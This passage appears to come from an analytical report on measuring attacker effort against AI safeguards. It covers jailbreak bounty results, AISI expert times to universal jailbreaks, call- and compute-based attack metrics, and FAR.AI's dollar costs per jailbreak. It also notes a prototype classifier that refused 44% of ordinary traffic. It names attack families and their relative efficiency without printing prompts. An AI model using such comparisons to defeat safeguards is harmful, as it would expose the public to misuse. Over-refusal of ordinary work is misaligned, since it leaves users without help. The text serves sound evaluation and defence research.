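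### What the totals can show

For tests without a break, the bound derived above is three breaks divided by the number of hours. For the demonstration, which had one break, the table gives a 95% Poisson interval, the range of constant break rates at which a count of one would not be surprising.

| Exercise | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Break rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
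| Prototype | over 3,000 | 0 | up to one per 1,000 hours |
| Public demonstration | about 3,700 | 1 | from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, production-grade | about 1,700 | 0 | up to one per 570 hours |

The interval for the demonstration is very wide because it is based on only one break. If the true rate were one break per 660 hours, attackers would make 5.6 breaks on average in 3,700 hours and would have only a 2.5% chance of making one or none. If it were one per 146,000 hours, they would have only a 2.5% chance of making at least one in the same time.

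All three results would be unsurprising if every system had the same break rate. At one break per 2,000 hours, for example, the prototype would have a 22% chance of surviving 3,000 hours, and the production-grade system a 43% chance of surviving 1,700. Hours alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the later system is stronger. The prototype has the better limit, but only because people attacked it for longer.

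Even these limits depend on how hours and breaks are counted. With the average estimate of 4,720 hours, the prototype's limit improves to one break per 1,570 hours. If the report that exploited the deployment fault counts as a break, the limit based on 3,000 hours is only one break per 630 hours.

### Other evidence that the later system is stronger

Cunningham and colleagues rely mainly on high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because their campaigns differed in size. This rate was 3.7 times as high for the last-generation system as for the production-grade one, but the comparison is based on 13 vulnerabilities in the older system and one in the newer. If both systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time.

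The evidence for reading inputs and outputs together is better. Red-teamers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that do so, and 13 in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system. A gap that large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, but one resourceful person can find several vulnerabilities, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

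The count of universal jailbreaks adds little evidence. At the last-generation system's rate of four in 695,000 queries, red-teamers would find 1.1 on average in the 198,000 queries the production-grade system faced, and would find none about 32% of the time. The two-stage system's results are a more specific reason for caution. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 queries, nearly three times as many, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. More recently, Zhu and colleagues' automated attack got most of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers.

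Changes to the programme further complicate the comparison. For the two newest systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000, stopped charging queries to participants' credits, and handed out old questions with their grading checklists. These changes should have made breaks more likely, so the low rates are more impressive than they look. However, they reduced the rewards for methods that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting the partial successes that count as high-risk vulnerabilities. They also replaced four of the eight questions, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

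The researchers also replayed old attacks against new classifiers. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from human red-teaming, a probe combined with a small classifier allowed fewer successful attacks than either did alone. Sharma and colleagues similarly reused a tenth of the queries from the prototype exercise. The success rate was about 14% for Claude with only its ordinary safety training, 0.5% with both classifiers, and lower still with their improved classifiers. But such replays favour a new system because nobody designed those attacks to defeat it.

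The clearest improvement is in the refusal rate. The prototype refused 44% of traffic, so it had no practical use, however long it withstood attack. The production-grade system refused 0.05% of real traffic in a one-month trial, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attempts. That result is much more useful than the prototype's, even if the production-grade system turns out to be no harder to break.

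### What an hour contains

For the production-grade system, Cunningham and colleagues used fixed five-minute intervals instead of fitting the interval length to participants' reports. A red-teamer who sends one query and then thinks for half an hour gets credit for five minutes, and one who practises on another model gets none. A red-teamer whose script sends queries all night gets credit for the whole night. An hour in one exercise may therefore represent more or less work than an hour in the other.

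Participants in the production-grade exercise probably automated some of their attempts. They made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, an average of one every 32 seconds, which is hard to sustain by hand. Automation seems to have had less effect on the estimate for the prototype, where the total changed by less than 150 hours when Sharma and colleagues removed traffic that was too fast for a human.

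The totals also don't show how long each person worked. The 183 people who spent 4,720 hours averaged about 26 hours each, and the demonstration's 339 counted participants, who spent 3,700 hours, averaged about 11. If the demonstration's full total was close to 10,000 hours, the other 13,600 or so people who tried it averaged roughly half an hour each. Few of them can have done much more than learn how the system behaved.

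The rate of one break per 3,700 hours overstates the time a successful attacker needs, because most of those hours belonged to people who did not succeed. The demonstration lasted a week, so the two people on the winning team could have spent at most 336 hours between them, even without sleep. The self-reported times in the later study are closer to what a successful attacker spends. The four universal jailbreaks on the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours, and the only one on the exchange classifier took 100. These times leave out everyone who failed, so a typical red-teamer would need longer, but 27 hours is more relevant than 3,700 to a developer worried about the best attackers.

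Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production-grade system also had the highest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. This is weak evidence of its strength, because testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in it. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally strong.

### OpenAI's prizes

OpenAI has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks on biological or chemical topics since July 2025. Its general safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private campaigns.

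| Start | Target | Top prize | What the winner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | Get answers to ten questions with one prompt, each time in a new chat |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 | The same, without triggering moderation |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | $25,000 | Get answers to five questions with one prompt in a new chat, without triggering moderation |
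| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | $50,000 | Defeat OpenAI's set biosafety challenge with a universal jailbreak |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. That smaller prize separated a universal jailbreak from a collection of narrow ones, much as the demonstration's two prizes had done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) listed only the main prize and possible smaller awards for partial success. Because of the rule about moderation, the test accounts for detection, which a count of hours leaves out.

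In each programme, OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements for the first three programmes covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. When OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize and made the programme permanent, it did not say in its announcement whether anyone had won an earlier prize, how many people had taken part or how long they had worked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a prize has gone unwon or OpenAI has paid it without announcing it.

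In May 2025, Anthropic moved participants from a short bounty programme to a new one for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). It also runs a standing programme through the bounty platform HackerOne, partly to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed $25,000 prize probably doesn't show that a universal jailbreak costs more than $25,000. Schechter's argument for using rewards as a lower limit on cost would support that conclusion, but its assumptions are unlikely to hold under the rules of these contests.

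Only the first winner gets the full $25,000 prize. Suppose ten equally good red-teamers each expect the other nine to compete. Even if one of them is certain to win, each person's expected winnings are only $2,500. If a break would take any of them 50 hours, and they value their time at $100 an hour, each attempt would cost $5,000. If money were their only motive, none would try, and the prize would go unclaimed even though a break would cost only a fifth of it. Some would still take part out of curiosity or for the reputation, but a non-disclosure agreement reduces the reputation they can gain.

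Good red-teamers may also have better-paid work. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI's separate bug bounty programme now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. That is more than three times the current prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the prototype exercise, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours.

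An unclaimed prize also doesn't show what people outside the contest could do. OpenAI, which had built special test configurations to help UK AISI, says the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on its safeguards between May and August 2025. Those reports may not have described universal jailbreaks, but they show that skilled testers with good access were finding weaknesses around the time OpenAI opened its first contest.

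Still, an unclaimed prize is some evidence of a defense's strength. OpenAI could strengthen that evidence by publishing the number of active participants, their hours and their best partial results, which it could do without revealing any method. A prize that someone wins is easier to interpret. The winning team in Anthropic's demonstration received $20,000 for a universal jailbreak, so on Schechter's reasoning that system cost at most about $20,000 to break, provided the team did not put in more work than the money was worth to them.

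## Expert hours reported by government testers and developers

Paid exercises depend on whoever chooses to take part, and most participants find nothing. AISI, the UK government's testing body, instead has its own experts act as attackers, and it has published how long they took to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system they tested, so the published figures are actual times to a break, whereas most paid exercises gave only lower bounds.

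### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known comparison comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025. It compares two unnamed systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. On the older system, Model A, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the attack had a 98% success rate. On Model B, the expert work took over seven hours and required a new, more complex attack, which had an 89% success rate. AISI reports that the work on Model B took roughly 40 times as long.

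The ten minutes exclude the work others did to find and publish the weakness in Model A, whereas the seven hours include inventing an attack. The ratio therefore depends partly on whether Model A's developer had fixed that weakness before the test. If it had, the expert might have needed one hour, for a ratio of about 7, or five hours, for a ratio of about 1.4. The seven-hour figure could also go out of date quickly. If someone published the new attack before Model B's developer fixed the weakness, the next person could use it in minutes.

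The change in the kind of attack is probably more informative than the ratio. Someone who can only copy jailbreaks from the internet could have misused Model A but would have failed with Model B until a working attack became public. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

AISI describes the two attacks as similarly successful, but the difference between 98% and 89% would matter under Anthropic's rule that a method must answer all ten questions. If success on each question is independent, an attack with a 98% success rate has about an 82% chance of answering all ten, and one with an 89% success rate has about a 31% chance. Under that rule, the testers would probably have needed more hours on Model B.

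Two times are also too few to estimate the size of an improvement precisely. Suppose each time is a single draw from a process with a constant break rate. If the systems were equally hard to break, the chance that the second time would be at least r times the first is 1/(1 + r). For r = 42, that is 1/43, or about 2.3%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the true average times runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600. A constant rate also poorly describes an expert who starts with a list of known attacks, since the first one may work immediately.

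AISI has studied more than 30 systems, though it may not have tested the safeguards of all of them. It chose this pair as an example of progress, so a typical pair would probably show less improvement. Computer Weekly reported that the time had risen from minutes to several hours "across multiple model generations", which suggests a trend, but the comparison covered only two systems.

### Differences between providers, harms and types of access

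Xander Davies, whose team at AISI carries out these attacks, reported more of the team's times in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He probably gave the talk in the second half of 2025, since he mentions recent work on GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. He called time to a break "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. The table combines his figures with those AISI published.

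| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Provider, same type of request | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) | About 30 |
| Access to the model's weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) | About 15 |

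A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computers, switch off its classifiers and cheaply undo its refusal training. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies that people already have.

For the last three comparisons, AISI required answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. For Models A and B, it checked only whether the model complied, and warned that compliance does not show whether the information is correct or usable by a novice. The seven hours and the five hours are therefore not directly comparable.

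The time needed to jailbreak a single model varied with the type of request almost as much as it did between two models separated by six months of progress. A developer can therefore accurately report that its model is very hard to jailbreak even while users post embarrassing answers from it. Davies thinks this is one reason outsiders find the state of jailbreaking so hard to follow. Protection can also be uneven within one category of request. AISI found that some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the measured time depends partly on which requests the testers choose.

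The differences between providers matter most when an attacker is willing to use any model. One closed model took 30 minutes to jailbreak, only ten minutes longer than the open model. If that closed model could do everything the attacker needed, its competitor's safeguard, which took five hours to break, would add little protection. The safeguard would add more if the competitor's model were the only one capable enough to help.

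AISI bases its case for strong safeguards on that second situation. It expects the cost of building a model with any given capability to keep falling, so developers probably cannot keep every capable system well defended forever. Good safeguards on the most capable systems can still create what AISI calls an adaptation buffer, a period when defenders know about a dangerous capability but most malicious people cannot yet use it. AISI cites external estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, which suggests the buffer could be similarly short, although the estimates are for general capability and not for biology in particular.

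### Why safeguards improved

Davies and AISI now attribute most of the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards. Davies says that when he started working on jailbreaks, people thought smarter models might understand a situation well enough to refuse.

Their evidence against the older view comes from a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents (models that can take actions with software tools). AISI compared each model's resistance to a set of attacks from the competition with its score on GPQA, a standard test of capability. R² was 0.097, so a linear fit to GPQA scores accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance. More capable models were slightly more resistant, but Davies contrasted this small effect with the 40-fold difference between Models A and B.

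This is reasonable evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model secure, but weaker evidence that investment does. AISI did not measure what each developer spent, and much of the remaining 90% could come from other causes, including chance. The competition also measured success rates against agents, which may not correspond to the time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

The model that lasted ten minutes in one case and five hours in another is better evidence. It was equally capable in both, so something specific to biology must explain the difference. Davies attributes it to the extra work that companies put into a small set of biological requests. The level of legitimate demand may also contribute. AISI points out that a developer can protect a category more easily if few people have legitimate reasons to ask about it, because strict filters then block less useful work.

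A more capable model can also weaken a safeguard, because it may be able to converse with an attacker in a language or code that a less capable monitoring model does not understand. A developer that upgrades the main model may therefore have to upgrade the monitor to keep the same protection.

### What AISI has not disclosed

AISI withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and doesn't name the models or companies. These precautions are sensible, but its reports therefore omit most of the conditions readers need to know to interpret a figure in hours.

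The number of experts who took part is unclear. AISI refers to a single expert red-teamer in its comparison, while Davies speaks of how long it took "us". If three people worked together for seven hours, they spent 21 expert hours in total. If several worked separately and AISI reported the first success, the reported time would be shorter than a typical expert needs. For example, if five experts each had the same constant chance of success per hour, the first success would come, on average, in a fifth of the time one expert would take, so seven hours would correspond to 35 hours for one expert.

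The reported times probably also leave out earlier work. By the time of the talk, Davies's team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers and had built up techniques that a newcomer would have to learn or rediscover. If the experts improved during the six months between the two systems, they would have broken Model B faster than they could have at the start, and the 40-fold ratio would understate how much the safeguards improved.

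AISI reaches models through an API, which lets its own software send them requests. It sometimes gets this access before release, or with safeguards that differ from those on the public version, but it does not say whether either applied to Models A and B. It also does not say whether its testers risked account bans, which would slow an outsider down. If AISI tested an unfinished version that lacked a classifier the developer added before release, the reported time would be for a weaker system than the public one.

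Developers also help the testers. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), BrainAI Pro's summary of OpenAI's own account, says that OpenAI shared unpublished tools and design details, then used the universal jailbreaks AISI had found to measure improvements to its monitoring. This help improves testing because the experts spend less time working out how the safeguards are arranged, but it also makes the times hard to compare. If AISI knew the design of Model B but not of Model A, the ratio is too low, and in the reverse case it is too high.

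Finally, AISI reports one time per system and no measure of variation. Measuring variation would require several experts of similar skill who had not discussed the model, because an expert who repeated the test would already know the answer. Finding them is difficult when few people are good at this work.

Most of these conditions make the published time shorter than an outsider would need, so seven hours is best treated as a low estimate for an equally talented person without the team's experience or the developer's help. The red-teamers who broke Anthropic's last-generation classifiers reported an average of 27 hours, but because we don't know which system Model B was, we can't tell whether the difference is due to the testers or the safeguards.

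### The Institute's principles for testing safeguards

In February 2025, before it published any of these times, AISI proposed a standard testing procedure in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which came with a template for developers to fill in. AISI's shorter account, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, describes five steps. It does not specify how to count hours, but most of the steps affect what readers can conclude from a reported number of hours.

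The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, ideally specifying which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. AISI gives the example of requiring that safeguards stop users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. No system that AISI has tested would meet a requirement like this if taken literally, since each had a universal jailbreak. A developer could instead require that a person with no jailbreaking experience fail to jailbreak the model after a month of full-time work. Testers could then ask whether seven hours of expert time is enough to support a claim that the safeguards meet this requirement.

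In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards under three headings. System safeguards stop someone who has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. An expert who works through an approved connection mainly tests system safeguards. The time the expert takes may give no information about how long a stranger would need to get an account, or how quickly the developer would notice the attack and fix the weakness.

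The third step is to gather evidence. AISI accepts several kinds, including red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks, and wants third parties either to produce the evidence or to assess it. Red-teamers may attack all the safeguards together or one at a time. The two approaches measure different things, because an attack that beats the model's refusal training may still fail against a classifier.

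The developer then plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that has not changed. A reported number of hours therefore needs a date as well as a model version. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that its safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI suggests having outsiders critique this reasoning and publishing it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. AISI's later *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such an argument and uses estimates of effort as inputs to a risk model.

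### Times for named models

AISI's more recent results on OpenAI's models include times for named models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model, describes targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology before the release. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

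According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working during long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill, so the jailbreak tax was apparently small.

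| System | Domain | Testers and set-up | Time to a universal jailbreak | Result | Was a fix retested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (unnamed) | Biological misuse | AISI, API access | 10 minutes | 98% success | Not disclosed |
| Model B (unnamed) | Biological misuse | AISI, API access | Over 7 hours | 89% success | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | AISI, with requests from OpenAI | 6 hours | Worked on all requests | OpenAI made several updates, but AISI could not verify the final version |
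| GPT-5.6 | Cyber misuse | AISI, several rounds before launch | Within hours for some | A universal jailbreak in every round | OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but AISI expected testers to find similar ones |

The six hours for GPT-5.5 are far longer than the ten minutes AISI had needed for a non-biological request on an earlier model. The difference would fit Davies's argument if OpenAI had invested more in its cyber safeguards in the meantime. But AISI did not say which company made the earlier model or which harm it tested, so the comparison is only suggestive.

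The last column matters most for judging how secure the released models were. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them, so the six hours apply to an earlier configuration. The final configuration is presumably harder to break with the same attack. We don't know how much longer a new attack would take, because a repair may block only the reported method or may remove the weakness behind a whole family of methods. A second timed test would help distinguish these cases.

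AISI succeeded against GPT-5.6 in every round. If OpenAI repaired its safeguards between rounds, this suggests that each repair left other attacks that testers could still find. AISI also expected testers to find more, which supports this reading. But "within hours" could mean two hours or 20, and without the time for each round, readers cannot tell whether the work was getting harder.

### Refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra

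OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but these figures cannot be converted into hours of attacker effort. Finding a reusable method might take an attacker five times as long as before, 500 times as long, or no longer at all if one type of attack still works reliably.

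OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models that were told to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the earlier models' low scores unsurprising. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training.

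The other test is closer to a measure of effort. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the results show how its resistance declines as the number of attempts grows. Astra did better than earlier models. However, OpenAI ran both tests on the main model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product, so neither test measures the effort needed to break the complete system.

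The card gives times for Astra's own attacks on software. Working without human guidance, Astra took 29 hours to develop an attack on a web browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official version. These times show why Astra's safeguards matter, but not how long anyone would need to get past them.

OpenAI's reasoning about biological weapons nevertheless fits well with measuring attacker effort. Like Sharma and colleagues, OpenAI is less concerned about one harmful answer than about repeated help over many steps, so it uses refusals, blocks and bans to create what it calls "meaningful friction". A refusal rate measures only indirectly the time and trouble this friction causes an attacker.

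The time a tester needs to jailbreak Astra could also depend on the tester's account, because OpenAI can make the model more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A report would therefore need to state whether the account was trusted or flagged. OpenAI also considers attackers who divide a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. These attackers might never need a universal jailbreak, so the time to find one would overstate how well the safeguards hold them back.

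Expert hours may also become a less stable unit as experts' tools improve. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With a tool like this, an expert might spend an hour setting up an attack that runs for days, so most of the effort would be queries and computation.

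## Effort counted in attempts, computation and dollars

When software carries out most of an attack, an expert's working hours don't measure most of the effort. Some evaluators therefore count what a computer can log, such as requests to the model, the computation they use, or their cost in dollars. These counts are exact, whereas Anthropic had to estimate its red-teamers' hours from the timing of their queries. An evaluator can also run identical attacks against many models, which is difficult with experts because they learn from each model they break.

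### Attempts

The simplest unit is the attempt, meaning one prompt sent to the model and one response received. Suppose an attack needs three attempts per request on one model and 90 on another. Its success rate within 100 attempts is 100% on both, but its average number of attempts is 30 times as high on the second.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, count attempts in target calls, meaning calls to the model under attack. Each response counts as one call, even if the attacker requests several at once. They chose this unit partly because every attack on a closed model has to query that model, while only some attacks also use a second model to write prompts. Real attackers also have a limited number of calls, since providers cap the requests each account can send and may ban accounts that send suspicious ones. An outsider can count calls exactly but can only guess how much computation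 a closed model uses.

Besides the success rate within B calls, they report the average target calls,

ATC = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n,

where n is the number of harmful requests and cᵢ is the number of calls up to the first success on request i. If the attack never succeeds on a request, they set cᵢ to the limit, B.

The researchers re-tested 11 published attacks on five models with 200 requests from HarmBench. The table gives averages over the five models for four of the attacks, with a limit of 100 calls per request.

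| Attack | Success rate within 100 calls | Average target calls | Uses a second model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 | Yes |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 | No |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 | Yes |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 | Yes |

Which attack succeeded more often depended on the call limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. A developer who tested only with low call limits would therefore misidentify the more successful attack if its users could keep trying.

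Average target calls understate an attacker's effort when many requests never succeed, because the average counts a failure after 100 calls as a success on the hundredth. One attack on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, failed on all 200 requests and averaged exactly 100 calls, the limit. The estimate for censored results described earlier, total effort divided by the number of successes, is more informative. Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o, with an average of 64.2 calls per request. The estimate is therefore 64.2/0.545, or about 118 calls per success, although it assumes that all requests are equally hard.

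Counting calls to the target also leaves out the work of the second model. ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it may rewrite a prompt many times before sending it. He and colleagues count calls to the two models separately, and none of the attacks that use a second model was the most efficient on both counts. Which count matters more depends on the attacker. Someone with a powerful computer but only one account would accept more computation on their own machine in order to send fewer suspicious requests.

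He and colleagues then designed an attack to use few calls to either model. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 target calls, with an average of 7.19 calls to the second model. This test used a different grader, so the 85% is not directly comparable with the rates in the table.

All these figures are for answering one request at a time, so they measure the effort of finding narrow jailbreaks. They can still be used to estimate the effort of a long project. For the 60-question project imagined earlier, an attack averaging 3.9 calls per question would need about 234 calls, and one averaging 42.5 would need 2,550. The first attack gives the attacker no single prompt to reuse, but the attacker can reuse the program that finds the prompts. Because that program needs so few calls per question, it is almost as useful as a universal jailbreak.

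Evaluators use similar limits for other kinds of attack. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the startup Gray Swan measures how often prompt injection compromises a model within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

### Computation

Cryptographers describe the strength of a code by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the idea to jailbreaks. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs, and estimate the number for one pass through a model as

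C ≈ 2 × N × L,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes a 300-token answer uses about 4.8 trillion operations, or 4.8 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations of the target model, the grader and any model that helps write the prompts. Some attacks also need a calculation that runs backwards through the target model, which they count as about twice as expensive as a forward pass.

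Their main measure is the computation to 50% risk. They let each attack make up to ten attempts per request, find the number of attempts by which it has succeeded on at least half of the requests, and report the average computation per request up to that point. If an attack never reaches half, they record the computation as infinite. This result is censored, because the attack might have reached half with more attempts.

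The table gives the results for Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. The unit is TFLOPs per request.

| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | Half not reached | Half not reached | 52.4 |
| After training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

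The model was hardest to break after the first stage of further training, and the later stages undid part of that gain. Success rates alone would have shown the same decline, but not the difference in computation between attacks. All three attacks succeeded on every request to the base model, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to succeed on half of the requests.

Computation is a misleading measure of resistance when the models differ in size. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests against the largest of three Qwen2.5 models as against the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the 20-fold increase could therefore come from the extra computation per step, with the largest model requiring only about a third more steps. With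 JailBroken, the increase was only 2.8-fold.

The absolute numbers are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The grader has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per response, which should take about 32 TFLOPs. Several published totals are lower than that, including the 9.2 for the base version of Tulu 3, so the researchers must have calculated them differently. The amounts of computation are small for anyone with access to a modern processor. The runs that used the most computation took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request.

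A comparison between Qwen3-4B and a version with extra safety training shows why testing a single attack is not enough to measure a defense. The extra training slightly increased the computation JailBroken needed, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. But GCG never reached a 50% success rate on the original model, while it reached that rate on the safety-trained one at 189 TFLOPs. The computation needed to attack the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

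He and colleagues object that outsiders cannot measure the computation of closed models, and that two attacks with equal computation can send very different numbers of suspicious requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer computation because it doesn't depend on the hardware and can be converted into energy, processor hours or dollars. Each argument is sound for a different kind of target. Computation is the better measure of effort for an attacker who runs an open model at home, with no account to lose. An attacker using Claude or ChatGPT pays by the token and risks a ban, so calls are a better unit. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not let the attacks adapt to any defense.

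### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, is the largest attempt so far to put a price on universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. Each fully specified combination is one candidate jailbreak. There are over 100 million valid combinations, so FAR.AI tested 1,000 random candidates, along with 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled.

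The four main models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. FAR.AI attacked them through their public APIs with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are for specific technical information with no stated purpose, and half make the harmful intent clear.

Running every candidate on every request would have been very expensive, so FAR.AI used three stages and dropped weak candidates early.

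| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak if it passes the third stage in any domain, which is the 75% criterion mentioned earlier. The short first stage should reject few good candidates, because a candidate that the grader marks as successful on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

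Three automated graders score each response. One checks whether the model complied, another checks whether the answer is relevant, and the third measures how much of a list of harmful details the answer contains. A response has to satisfy all three, which excludes harmless lists of safety advice that some models now give instead of refusing.

Of the random candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's candidates included several times as many for both models. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI ran the first stage on these two models at a medium reasoning setting and on the other two at a high setting. Models are usually easier to jailbreak at medium, so the set-up did not favour the two that performed best.

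FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines the two sets and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is a different combination of techniques, but many share some of the same techniques, so one fix might block a large number of them.

### Two dollar figures

FAR.AI publishes two kinds of cost, which are easy to confuse. One is the average spend per universal jailbreak, calculated by dividing the total API bill for testing the random candidates on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This was $58 for Grok 4.5, which implies a total of about $3,650 for 63 jailbreaks, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

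The other is an estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in a particular domain and then stop.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
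| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the average spend per jailbreak was $24, and the estimated cost of finding a single jailbreak was $206. FAR.AI says it made the second estimate because a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, but stopping at the first success would hardly change the figure by itself. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes after about 16 candidates on average, almost the same as the rate of one success per 16 candidates over the whole test. The second estimate is higher mainly because FAR.AI assumes a longer confirmation test and adds a correction for similar candidates.

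Developing a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that works in at least one domain cost $58 on average, and no candidate was universal in the biological domain. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates these results by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested.

### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding one

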